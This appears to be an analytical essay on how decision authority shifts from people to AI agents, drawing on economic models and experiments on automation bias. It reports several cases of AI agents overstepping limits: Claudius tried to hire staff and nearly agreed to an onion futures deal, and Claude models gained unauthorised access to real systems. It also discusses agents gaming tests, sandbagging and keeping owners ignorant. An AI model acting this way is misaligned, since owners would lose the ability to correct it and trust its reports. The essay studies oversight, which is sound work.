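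Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives newer figures. Users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They seem to pay more attention to what the agent sets out to do than to the individual commands, which is roughly how a manager treats a competent employee.

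Many users had stopped answering permission requests. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written their own rules to allow certain commands automatically, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

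### When the vendor changes the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it no longer asks most individual and small-team users for permission by default. In new sessions, a second AI system, a classifier, now checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at something outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, also has an automated review mode.

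Companies that adopted the classifier early had practical reasons. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) explains that the person reviewing each command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. The payroll company Gusto adopted it because engineers tired of permission requests had begun to bypass the checks entirely. In Anthropic's own trial, the classifier caught far more planted dangerous commands than people did. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests do not make people behave safely, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

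This change does not fit neatly into the five stages, because every action is still reviewed, but by software instead of a person. It is also unusual because the vendor made the decision, not the user. When the vendor changed the default, someone who had never touched the settings went from approving every command to approving almost none. The change is easy to undo, since a user can switch modes with a keystroke and a company's administrators can turn off automatic review for everyone.

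### Shops with an AI manager

Coding agents mostly use computing power, but other agents handle money. Andon Labs, the start-up behind Andon Market, has studied what agents do with money for longer than most. It began with *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation in which an agent ran a vending machine with $500 and a daily fee of $2. A run ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. The best model ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one human who tried it. But even good models had runs in which they misread a delivery date and never recovered. In one of these runs, the agent decided to close the business, noticed that it was still being charged the fee, and tried to report this to the FBI. Nobody inside the simulation could correct the agent, and the researchers learned what had happened from the logs.

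In early 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic moved the test to a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. An agent called Claudius chose the stock and set the prices. Its instructions, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit and not to order far more than would fit. Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and, without telling the agent, also played the wholesaler.

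Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It lost the most by buying metal cubes, which had become a joke among the staff, and selling them for less than it had paid.

Customers noticed many of these mistakes and told Claudius about them. One pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when almost all its customers were Anthropic employees. Anthropic reports that Claudius agreed and announced it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Telling the agent about a problem did not change its behavior for long, so someone had to change its instructions or tools.

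Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used newer models and gave Claudius, the AI agent running the business, a customer database, a web browser and a constant view of what it had paid for each item. Claudius also had to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic deliberately gave it no means of paying suppliers, so a person had to approve every purchase. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks mostly disappeared.

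Anthropic also added a second agent, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive to supervise Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash denied over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Seymour Cash. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses, which is a reason to be cautious about having one AI system check another.

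People had to intervene several times. An engineer proposed that the shop agree in advance on a price for 400 pounds of onions, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that US law has banned onion futures since 1958. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. Claudius also became convinced that the staff had elected a man called Mihir as chief executive, and the people running the project had to put Seymour Cash back in charge.

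They succeeded, as they did each time they intervened. But this was a tiny shop whose customers were AI experts, many of them looking for its weaknesses. An ordinary company would probably have fewer people watching each agent, and those people would have other work to do.

Andon Market gives its AI agent, Luna, more money and fewer checks than Claudius had. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna was given $100,000 and told to make a profit. According to Vending Times, Luna also received a corporate card, so unlike Claudius it could pay for things itself. Less than two weeks after the store opened, Luna had already made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large unnecessary orders. It predicted that the store would be profitable within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

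These mistakes are fairly easy to notice. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes human attendants who greet customers and restock the shelves, and they would almost certainly notice a pile of surplus candles or a shift with nobody on it. They would find it much harder to notice that Luna had overlooked a cheaper supplier. Fortune reports that Andon Labs has also kept some limits of its own, including protections for the workers.

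### Spending limits and payment mandates

The simplest way to limit an AI agent's spending is to give it a card with a fixed balance or a spending cap. The card issuer declines any charge that exceeds the limit, however good the agent's reasons are and even if someone has tricked the agent. Firms can usually restrict the size of each payment, the monthly total and the type of seller. They need more than one of these restrictions, because an agent with a limit of $50 per purchase and no monthly limit can spend $10,000 in 200 purchases.

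A payment mandate also records what the user authorised. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, the agent fills a shopping cart, and a user who is present approves the exact items and price with a digital signature. A user who will be away signs conditions in advance, for example two concert tickets for at most $150 each, and the agent may buy once it finds an offer that meets them. The seller can check the signature before accepting the order. The bank or card network learns from a separate message that an agent is involved and whether the user was present. If the parties later disagree, they can compare the purchase with what the user signed.

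A user who signs for a particular shopping cart approves a single purchase, while one who signs conditions in advance comes closer to approving every purchase that meets them. If the conditions leave out something the user cares about, the AI system can buy something the user doesn't want. For example, "the cheapest flight to Rome in May" would allow a departure at four in the morning with two changes, and the user would have no grounds for complaint.

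Both methods cover payments, but agents can also make promises. The onion contract would have cost nothing when the shop agreed to it. The agreed price was $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total, and the shop would have had to pay the difference if the market price rose. If the price had doubled by January, the shop would have owed another $260. A limit on Claudius's card would not have stopped it from making the agreement, and a limit on Luna's card would not stop it from offering someone a job. To limit such commitments, the owner has to restrict which contracts the agent may make and tell the other party about the restriction.

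### How willing people are to hand over decisions

Surveys suggest that people's willingness to delegate to AI depends heavily on the kind of decision. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 73% of US adults said they would let AI help at least a little with everyday activities, yet most also wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. Attitudes to public decisions differ widely between countries. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Madrid, 51% of Europeans and 75% of Chinese respondents favoured replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm, while 60% of Americans opposed it. The question was hypothetical, and some of the support may be due more to people's opinions of politicians than to trust in algorithms.

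*Who's in Charge?* provides evidence from actual use. Two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, and a stronger one rated the rest for three kinds of risk:

- The conversation could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion.
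- The user leaves moral judgments to the AI system, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- The user leaves personal decisions or actions to it, for instance by sending a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it.

Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The most common was the risk of false beliefs, at 0.076%. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. The ratings are approximate. Over 95% were within one level of a human's rating, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

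Most of these figures describe a risk of harm, but 0.048% of conversations showed signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief, and 0.018% showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some users had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude wrote, and regretted it at once. The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret following advice never go back to the chatbot to say so.

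Users often asked for this kind of help and seemed to like it. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, since they often expressed regret in those conversations. The share of risky conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the model, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

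People delegate a great deal in software but seldom put their own judgment at risk. That risk is greater in personal matters, where they have no test to run and a flattering answer can feel like a good one. This is worrying for the people affected, but it is little evidence of who controls resources, since even users who let Claude write their messages could stop at any time. However, people in these cases often rated the result highly, which weakens the idea that people will naturally pull back when they delegate too much.

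### From doing the work to supervising it

The best evidence from ordinary companies comes from *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), by a Massachusetts Institute of Technology working group that studied more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing between 2023 and 2025. Where these companies used generative AI, employees did less of the work themselves and spent more time supervising the AI. Lawyers reviewed clauses that software had found, doctors corrected notes that it had written from recordings, and some customer service staff monitored a chatbot's conversations. Armstrong and Shah compare these employees with machinists, who went from operating mills by hand to overseeing computer-controlled ones.

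Armstrong and Shah found no significant layoffs linked to these uses, and in most cases a person stayed involved. Companies also chose carefully what to hand over. One technology company let a language model sort customers' questions but not answer them, because nobody could predict exactly what it would write. A simpler program sent a fixed reply to each type of question. Towards the end of the study, companies began to use agents for tasks such as processing insurance claims. Armstrong and Shah saw this as a modest step beyond older office software, which already handled routine cases and passed the difficult ones to a person.

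The study's sample probably makes the change look slower than it is. Most of the companies were large and well established, and such firms take years to reorganise. The researchers often spoke to managers rather than the people whose jobs had changed, and most of the interviews took place before AI agents became common. A new company built around agents from the start, like Andon Market, might never move employees from doing the work to supervising it, because it would not have hired people to do the work.

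EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) contrasts this study with Kulveit and colleagues' paper, which describes a possible future and offers no evidence that society has already lost control. That seems right, because the companies still set the tasks and shelved projects that did not work. The article also cites Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, who warned in August 2026 that long periods of automation may erode the skills people need to supervise agents.

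Two of Armstrong and Shah's observations suggest how companies could lose some control without deciding to. Many switched from building their own AI tools to buying them from vendors, so they had less need for in-house experts. Vendors also decided, as with Claude Code's new default, to add some AI features to software the companies already used, such as sales databases. Neither the companies nor their employees had any choice about adopting these features.

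Whether a company can take work back also depends on whether it still has employees who can do it. At the drug company BMS, employees use AI to help assemble the documents that regulators require to approve a medicine. Armstrong and Shah found that an experienced employee could check and correct the result, but a novice would have to rely on human experts. If BMS stopped training people to do this work by hand, it could go on approving the documents for years, but it would gradually have fewer employees who could tell whether the documents were right.

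## Information: how a better-informed agent comes to decide

A manager can have the final say on every document an AI system drafts and still approve them all, because checking one properly would take days. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) analyses the same problem among human bosses and subordinates. It distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Legal title gives an owner formal authority over a resource, but real authority tends to go to whoever knows more about the options.

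### Why owners approve what they have not checked

Suppose a firm has to choose a supplier from a long list. Some suppliers are so bad that picking one blindly would be worse than buying nothing. The owner can research the list, and so can an agent who works for the owner, but either may fail to learn anything useful. The model has three outcomes:

- The owner learns what the suppliers are worth and picks the best one, whatever the agent recommends.
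- Only the agent learns it. The agent recommends its own favourite, and the owner approves.
- Neither learns it, and the firm buys nothing.

When only the agent is informed about the options, the owner could refuse its recommendation but has nothing better to propose. Aghion and Tirole also assume that the agent's preferred option is always worth something to the owner, so the owner does better to approve it ("rubber-stamp" it, in their term) than to do nothing.

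Let the best supplier be worth 1 to the owner, and let $\alpha$ be what the agent's favourite is worth to the owner on average. If their interests coincide, $\alpha$ is 1. The owner learns the suppliers' worth with probability $E$ and the agent with probability $e$. The owner can then expect

$$E + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha - \frac{E^2}{2}$$

The first term comes from choosing personally, the second from approving the agent's choice, and the third is the cost of the owner's research. (Aghion and Tirole allow any cost that rises ever more steeply; $E^2/2$ is a simple stand-in.) A little more research gains the owner $1-\alpha e$, the difference between the best supplier and what the agent would have delivered on average, and costs $E$. The owner therefore stops at

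$$E = 1 - \alpha e$$

The agent in fact decides with probability $(1-E)e$. An owner with a loyal and well-informed agent has little reason to learn anything.

### A worked example

The figures below use invented values for illustration and treat $e$ as fixed. In the original model, the agent chooses how hard to investigate, and a subordinate who expects the boss to overrule everything makes less effort. An AI system doesn't dislike effort the way an employee does, so a fixed $e$ is probably a better assumption for an AI system.

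| Situation | $e$ | $\alpha$ | $E$ | Decisions the agent makes | Owner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 0 | – | 1.00 | 0% | 0.50 |
| Moderately informed agent | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 23% | 0.60 |
| Well-informed agent | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 88% | 0.90 |
| $\alpha$ falls, owner unaware | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.11 | 88% | 0.37 |
| $\alpha$ falls, owner aware | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 29% | 0.54 |

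When the agent improves from 0.5 to 0.99, the owner does less research and the agent's share of the decisions rises from about 23% to 88%. Although the owner has given up most of the decisions, the owner's payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.90.

Then $\alpha$ falls to 0.3. Perhaps the vendor has updated the model, or suppliers have learned to write product pages that sway the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent may act on a vendor's page that the owner never sees and would have rejected. An owner who doesn't notice the change keeps doing as little research as before and gets 0.37, less than with no agent. If the owner knew, they would go back to doing most of the research and get 0.54.

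Most of the drop from 0.90 happens whether or not the owner notices the change, because a disloyal agent is worth less. But the calculation leaves out that an owner who notices can replace the agent and perhaps get back to 0.90. So handing over decisions is rational here, and it is safe as long as the owner can find out that $\alpha$ has changed.

### How an owner might find out

The results are one source of information. In the example they fall by more than half, which a bookkeeper would spot if the benefits arrived as money within the month. The drop would be much harder to spot if the benefits took years to appear or varied a lot anyway, or if the owner learned of them only from the agent's reports.

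The owner can also use their own research to check the agent's recommendations. At $E = 0.11$, the owner knows the best option, and so can compare it with the agent's recommendation, in about one decision in nine. A firm that places 100 orders a month gets about eleven such comparisons a month, while a firm that makes one large investment a year would wait about nine years, on average, for its first. A change in the agent should therefore show soonest in small, frequent decisions, which are also the ones firms hand over first.

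The agent may influence how much the owner learns. Aghion and Tirole consider an agent who can make the owner's research easier by sharing information. Sharing benefits the agent only if the owner's preferred option gives the agent more than a fraction $e$ of what the agent's own preferred option would. An agent with $e = 0.99$ would therefore prefer to keep the owner ignorant unless their interests were almost identical. This applies only to AI systems that care whose choice is adopted. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), most present agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that is likely to change once agents act for many different people and organisations.

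An agent with no agenda can still end up making the decision. If it cuts a list of 100 suppliers to three, the manager who picks one of the three has never considered the other 97. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to this case: a system that chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers approve every decision.

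*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes that organisations adjust an AI system's authority continuously as they learn from its results. That is sensible, but a long good record can make an owner slow to react when results worsen. After 1,000 good orders, ten bad ones in a row still leave a simple average of 99%, so recent results have to count for more. The owner's approvals are even less informative than results if nobody reads what is being approved. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that training systems on such approvals would reward the behaviour that makes oversight ineffective, unless developers check the approvals against an independent measure.

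### Later models with AI systems in them

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model to AI but swapped the roles. In their version, the AI system picks the owner's best option whenever it finds that option, and a human employee has interests that differ from the owner's. They worry that the employee will "fall asleep at the wheel" as the AI system improves.

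In a simple version of Athey and colleagues' model, suppose the employee's favourite option is worth 0.9 to the owner. Without an AI system, the employee always finds it and the owner gets 0.90. If the owner adds an AI system that finds the best option half the time and gives it the final say, the employee makes only half the effort and the owner's payoff falls to about 0.73. The AI system has to succeed about 89% of the time before the owner gains from adding it. These figures assume an implausibly diligent employee, but the mechanism seems real enough, and Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm might deliberately use a less reliable system to keep its staff alert. A firm can therefore lose the information its employees would have found, even when the AI system is entirely loyal.

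Knowing what an agent wants may also not be enough to control it. Aghion and Tirole describe owners who let the agent act first and review the decision later. If reversing a decision costs $500, such an owner will let a $200 mistake stand. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, goes further and assumes that the owner cannot reverse what the AI agent has already done, despite knowing its aims exactly.

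In Pinter's model, agents divide a firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without delivering the software the firm needs. They value the firm's profit as well as the test score, so an agent that cares only slightly about the score may divert no capacity. Market prices also restrain them. If all agents divert capacity, firms want fewer workers, wages fall, and useful work becomes more profitable at the margin.

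But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm, which makes honest work less rewarding while leaving the test score intact. In one numerical example, where the shared loss would destroy 99% of output, agents in the same economy can end up diverting about 3% of capacity or about 87%, depending on what they expect other agents to do. Pinter also asked four AI models for plausible values. Their central guesses imply that agents would divert between 1% and 7%, but nobody measured actual diversion, so this range is reassuring only if one trusts the guesses.

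In an extension of the model, owners can pay in advance for verification, such as hidden tests. More verification reduces diversion, but if all firms do more of it, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which partly cancels the gain. Pinter finds that moving a little money from AI capacity to verification still makes people better off, but firms acting alone would not do this because each ignores its effect on the shared risk.

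Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect verification to become the bottleneck. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. They note that the first widely used AI products produced output people can check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. As agents take on longer tasks, it becomes rational for each firm to deploy them without verification, even though the hidden risks build up for everyone. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, $e$ rises while the owner's research takes no less effort.

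### Hanson and his critics

Economists call these principal-agent problems, where the principal is the owner or employer. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that the large literature on these problems gives little support to fears about AI. Hanson was responding to Paul Christiano, who had predicted that AI systems would pursue easily measured goals until people could no longer influence the direction of society.

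An employer can lose in two ways by using an agent. The agent may earn extra, called agency rents, because the employer cannot see everything it knows and does. It may also deliver less of what the employer wants. Hanson thought it plausible that both losses grow in proportion to the work, so that an agent who does twice as much wastes about twice as much and the employer still gains overall. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when agents can hide more, when results are noisier and when agents can easily coordinate. They have not found that smarter agents make these problems worse, all else equal. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents and still produce modest losses. Hanson wrote that anyone who thinks AI is radically different should have to show why.

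The worked example partly supports this. When the owner knows $\alpha$, a better-informed agent always leaves the owner better off, even if $\alpha$ is only 0.3. But if $\alpha$ falls from 0.9 to 0.3 without the owner's knowledge, the owner gets 0.47 with the moderately informed agent and 0.37 with the well-informed one. "All else equal" therefore has to include what the owner knows, and there is no obvious reason to expect that to stay equal as agents improve.

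Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous agency rents. He said it did not. Ordinary rents would gradually make AI systems rich as a group, and humans would have a competitor for the first time. People would probably still be wealthier than before, unless conflict with AI systems left them worse off, but their share of influence would shrink. Agency models do not address this relative disempowerment, because they measure how much an agent extracts, not what it does with the proceeds. Carlier and Davidson observe that if an employee spends his wages on a gun and shoots his employer, an economist would not count the shooting as an agency rent.

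Their review also found that the existing models fit AI poorly. After an extensive search and conversations with several contract theorists, they knew of only two papers in which the employer reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the employer knows every action the agent could take. They asked the economist Daniel Garrett about a case that such models leave out, in which an employer rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide, expecting it to capture carbon, and never thinks of a chemical reaction that would reduce carbon dioxide but indirectly kill everyone. Garrett replied that economists perhaps give such cases little attention because the conclusion follows so immediately, and that economists' work doesn't show such outcomes to be impossible.

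Carlier and Davidson did not expect a general answer to how much AI systems could extract, because small changes in assumptions change the results. AI systems would be able to extract more when tasks are complex and hard to monitor. Competition might reduce the amount, since AI systems are easy to copy and an owner could choose among many near-identical agents.

They were less worried that AI systems might become too powerful for courts to hold to a contract, arguing that people would promptly realise this and stop using the systems. That seems too optimistic about how soon people would notice. The owner in the fourth row of the table would be better off without an agent but keeps using one because nothing has prompted the owner to reconsider. The review is persuasive on the main point, and the literature is weak evidence for either side. Hanson's demand for a reason why AI would be different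 still stands, and the best answer so far is that the employer would usually understand less than the agent.

### Software and companies

Grace and Young list the reply that people already own far superior software. The reply works well for a calculator, whose user accepts every answer unchecked and is better off for it, because arithmetic has one right answer and a calculator is not biased towards anyone. It is weaker for a shopping app that ranks suppliers, because the app's maker may take commission from some of them and can change the ranking overnight, and a user could not detect either from a single recommendation. An AI purchasing agent is more like the shopping app.

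In a better version of the software argument, Grace argued in 2022 that AI agents should be compared with people who have AI tools of similar ability, not with unaided people. Using a tool takes a little extra time, which matters in fast, minor tasks but hardly at all in a one-off financial decision, so people might keep up with AI agents where the stakes are highest.

In the model, tools lower the cost of the owner's research. In the example with the well-informed agent, halving this cost raises $E$ from 0.11 to 0.22, but the agent still makes 77% of the decisions because the owner gains so little from researching an apparently loyal agent's choices. The tools are also AI systems, and Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence when both have the same blind spots.

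Distrust has a larger effect. Grace expected people to avoid systems whose values they could not verify, even if the systems were fine. An owner who thought $\alpha$ equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3 would raise $E$ to 0.41, and the agent's share of the decisions would fall from 88% to 59%. Such distrust protects owners without their having to detect anything, though a few years of good results would probably weaken it.

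Companies are a harder case for those who expect humans to lose control. Grace took an argument for AI catastrophe, replaced "AI systems" with "corporations" throughout, and found that it would wrongly predict catastrophe from corporations too. Corporations pursue goals that do not match human values and can do far more than any individual, yet people mostly keep the problems within bounds. One can answer that companies consist of humans, or that they are not smart or coherent enough to be dangerous, but Grace pointed out that the argument about AI then has to mention those conditions.

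The most important difference for an owner's knowledge seems to be that companies consist of humans. Outsiders learn what a company is doing largely from people inside it, such as an engineer who leaks a memo or an accountant who refuses to sign. A firm run like Andon Market has few such people. Grace and Young's other safeguard, that AI systems would have to compete for users, depends on the competitors having different faults. A customer who switches to another purchasing agent built on the same model may still have the same problem.

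### Heirs and shareholders

Hanson and Ajeya Cotra both imagine a child who has to hire someone to manage a fortune, but they draw opposite conclusions. Hanson doubted that his twelve-year-old heir would be worse off if the available managers became smarter, and suspected the child would be better off. In the passage that AI Impacts quotes, Cotra's eight-year-old cannot tell which applicants are loyal.

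The worked example is surprisingly favourable to Hanson. An heir who assumes every manager is loyal ($\alpha = 0.9$), when some are disloyal ($\alpha = 0.3$), still does better on average with well-informed managers than with moderately informed ones, unless more than three-quarters of the applicants are disloyal. But the model assumes that even a disloyal manager's favourite option is worth something to the owner, whereas Cotra's heir could lose the whole trillion-dollar company. The worse a manager's favourite option can be for the heir, the fewer disloyal applicants it takes to reverse the result.

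Better tests of AI agents would help only to a limited extent. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies how to reward AI agents when the designer knows neither what they want nor what they can do. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) explains that, in this model, a capable agent can pretend to be less capable, but a less capable agent may not be able to fake abilities it lacks. Good performance on a test therefore shows that an agent is able but not that it is loyal, and poor performance may not show a lack of ability.

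AI developers can train a system, copy it, and watch the copies in thousands of staged situations. A child who inherits a business cannot do this with the people applying to manage it. This gives developers a large advantage, provided the system cannot tell a staged situation from a real one. But the child will grow up and may eventually understand the business as well as the manager does, whereas human owners have no such prospect if AI systems keep improving.

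Fabien Roger relied on a comparison with passive shareholders, who show that owners can know very little and still do well. Aghion and Tirole use them as an example of formal authority without much real authority. Shareholders have limited control over the board, which top executives may dominate, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. Dispersed ownership makes this worse. If an investigation would cost $10,000 and save a company $10 million, an investor with 0.01% of the shares would gain only $1,000, so nobody with a stake that small will pay for it alone.

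Shareholders cope with knowing less than managers because others do much of the checking. Auditors inspect the accounts, analysts compare firms, and a bidder who thinks the managers are wasting money can buy the company and dismiss them. Managers also want bonuses and fear prison, and it is unclear what would replace these motives in an AI system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that the remaining remedies are human review and constraints built into the agent. Carlier and Davidson thought computing power could serve as a wage for AI systems, but that works only for systems that want more of it. Selling their shares also gives shareholders little protection if the same AI system runs every other company.

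The comparison works best for owners who want money, because money is relatively easy to count. In the essay that Hanson criticised, Christiano imagined investors who wanted to have an impact on the world, and advisers who manipulated them into thinking they had. A pension fund would eventually notice if its dividends stopped, but someone who pays an AI-run charity to improve schools in another country sees only the charity's reports, and could go on paying for years even if the schools weren't improving.

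## Noticing: how well people detect bad automated decisions

Even an owner who has all the relevant information can fail to stop a bad decision. Automation bias means accepting a wrong recommendation, often despite evidence against it, as when an employee approves 500 candles for a small shop because the purchasing agent recommended them. Complacency means no longer checking. An employee who has stopped opening the list of orders would miss the candles, however obvious the mistake.

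In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed submarines. He had people watch a pointer tick around a dial and report its occasional double jumps, and within half an hour they were missing noticeably more of them. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked volunteers to fly a simulator by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers caught about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability kept changing, they caught about four-fifths. Volunteers whose only task was to watch the gauges had little trouble catching the faults. People seem to check less when a system is predictable and they have other work to do, and both conditions are true of most offices that use AI agents.

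Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured the two failures separately in a similar simulator in 1999. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of a set of events, compared with 59% for students whose aid failed to mention those events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges in front of them contradicted it.

### Experiments with job applicants, loans and diagnoses

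Recent experiments have found much the same with AI recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people use a simulated AI system to help them choose among equally qualified job applicants whose names and affiliations suggested different races. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, participants chose all groups at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

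In a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight filtered out almost none of the system's discrimination.

Doctors did better in a small trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), probably because they could judge each case from their own knowledge. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the rest. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores on those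 cases by a little under 25 percentage points, so the doctors must have resisted many of the bad suggestions.

Laboratory results may not carry over to ordinary work. Participants may be more careless than a bank's loan officer because they have less at stake. But they also work for an hour or so rather than for years, and in the doctors' trial half of the suggestions were wrong. An overseer who sees one error in a thousand decisions has much less reason to stay alert.

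### What a sample of decisions can catch

Few organisations can afford to have people review everything, so many review a sample. Let $q$ be the share of decisions that a person reviews and $d$, as before, the chance that the reviewer recognises an error. The reviewer then catches any given error with probability $qd$, and misses it with probability $1-qd$. If the errors are independent, the reviewer misses all $n$ of them with probability $(1-qd)^n$. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

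$$1-(1-qd)^n$$

| Share reviewed ($q$) | Chance of recognising an error ($d$) | Chance of catching a single error | Errors needed for a 90% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 460 |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 45 |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 4 |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 45 |
| Any | 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

Automation bias lowers $d$, and complacency can lower both $d$ and $q$. A bored employee who checks every order but recognises only 5% of the errors catches as many, on average, as a careful employee who checks every tenth order and recognises half. The careful employee also spends less time in total, provided each check takes less than ten times as long.

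Sampling works well for small errors that happen often. If a reviewer checks 1% of orders and has a 50% chance of recognizing an error in an order they check, an agent makes 200 errors on average by the time the reviewer catches one. At $20 each, those errors cost the firm $4,000, which it can probably absorb. But the time it takes to catch an error depends on the volume of orders. For a 90% chance of catching at least one, the agent has to make about 460 errors, which takes 460,000 orders if it gets one in a thousand wrong. A very large retailer might place that many in a short time, while a firm that places 100 a month would need almost 400 years.

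Sampling offers almost no protection against a single disastrous decision, which is another reason to review all the large ones. Even with every large decision reviewed, the firm's chance of catching a bad acquisition or long-term contract is only $d$. If $d$ is 50%, a second reviewer would raise the chance to 75% if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, but perhaps not at all if both relied on the same AI-written summary.

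The formula also assumes that every error is equally recognisable. If an agent instead has one fault that keeps causing the same error, and there is an even chance that the firm's reviewers can recognise that kind of error at all, then 460 errors give only a 45% chance of catching one. More errors can't raise that chance above 50%, even if the firm reviews every decision, because reviewers who can't recognise the error will miss it every time.

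The hiring experiment comes close to that last case. Because the applicants were equally qualified, no single recommendation was wrong, and a reviewer who looked at them one at a time had no errors to find. Counting the recommendations by race would have revealed the bias. In 1,000 choices between equally qualified applicants from two groups, the probability that chance alone would give either group at least 55% is below 1 in 500. But somebody has to think of counting by race, and an AI system can favour applicants on grounds that nobody has thought of, such as a writing style that resembles its own.

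Reviewers can also miss bad decisions because they don't check the right records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to be offline, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In July, Anthropic announced three cases after an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts. The search had missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts included the fourth case, from January.

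Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Machines can read far more than people can, which is the strongest practical argument for letting AI systems watch other AI systems. However, $q$ had been zero for the transcripts that mattered, and Anthropic discovered this only because an outside organisation was going to look at its records.

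### Reviewing twice as many code changes

Software firms keep unusually good records of what people check. A programmer normally submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads and approves before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

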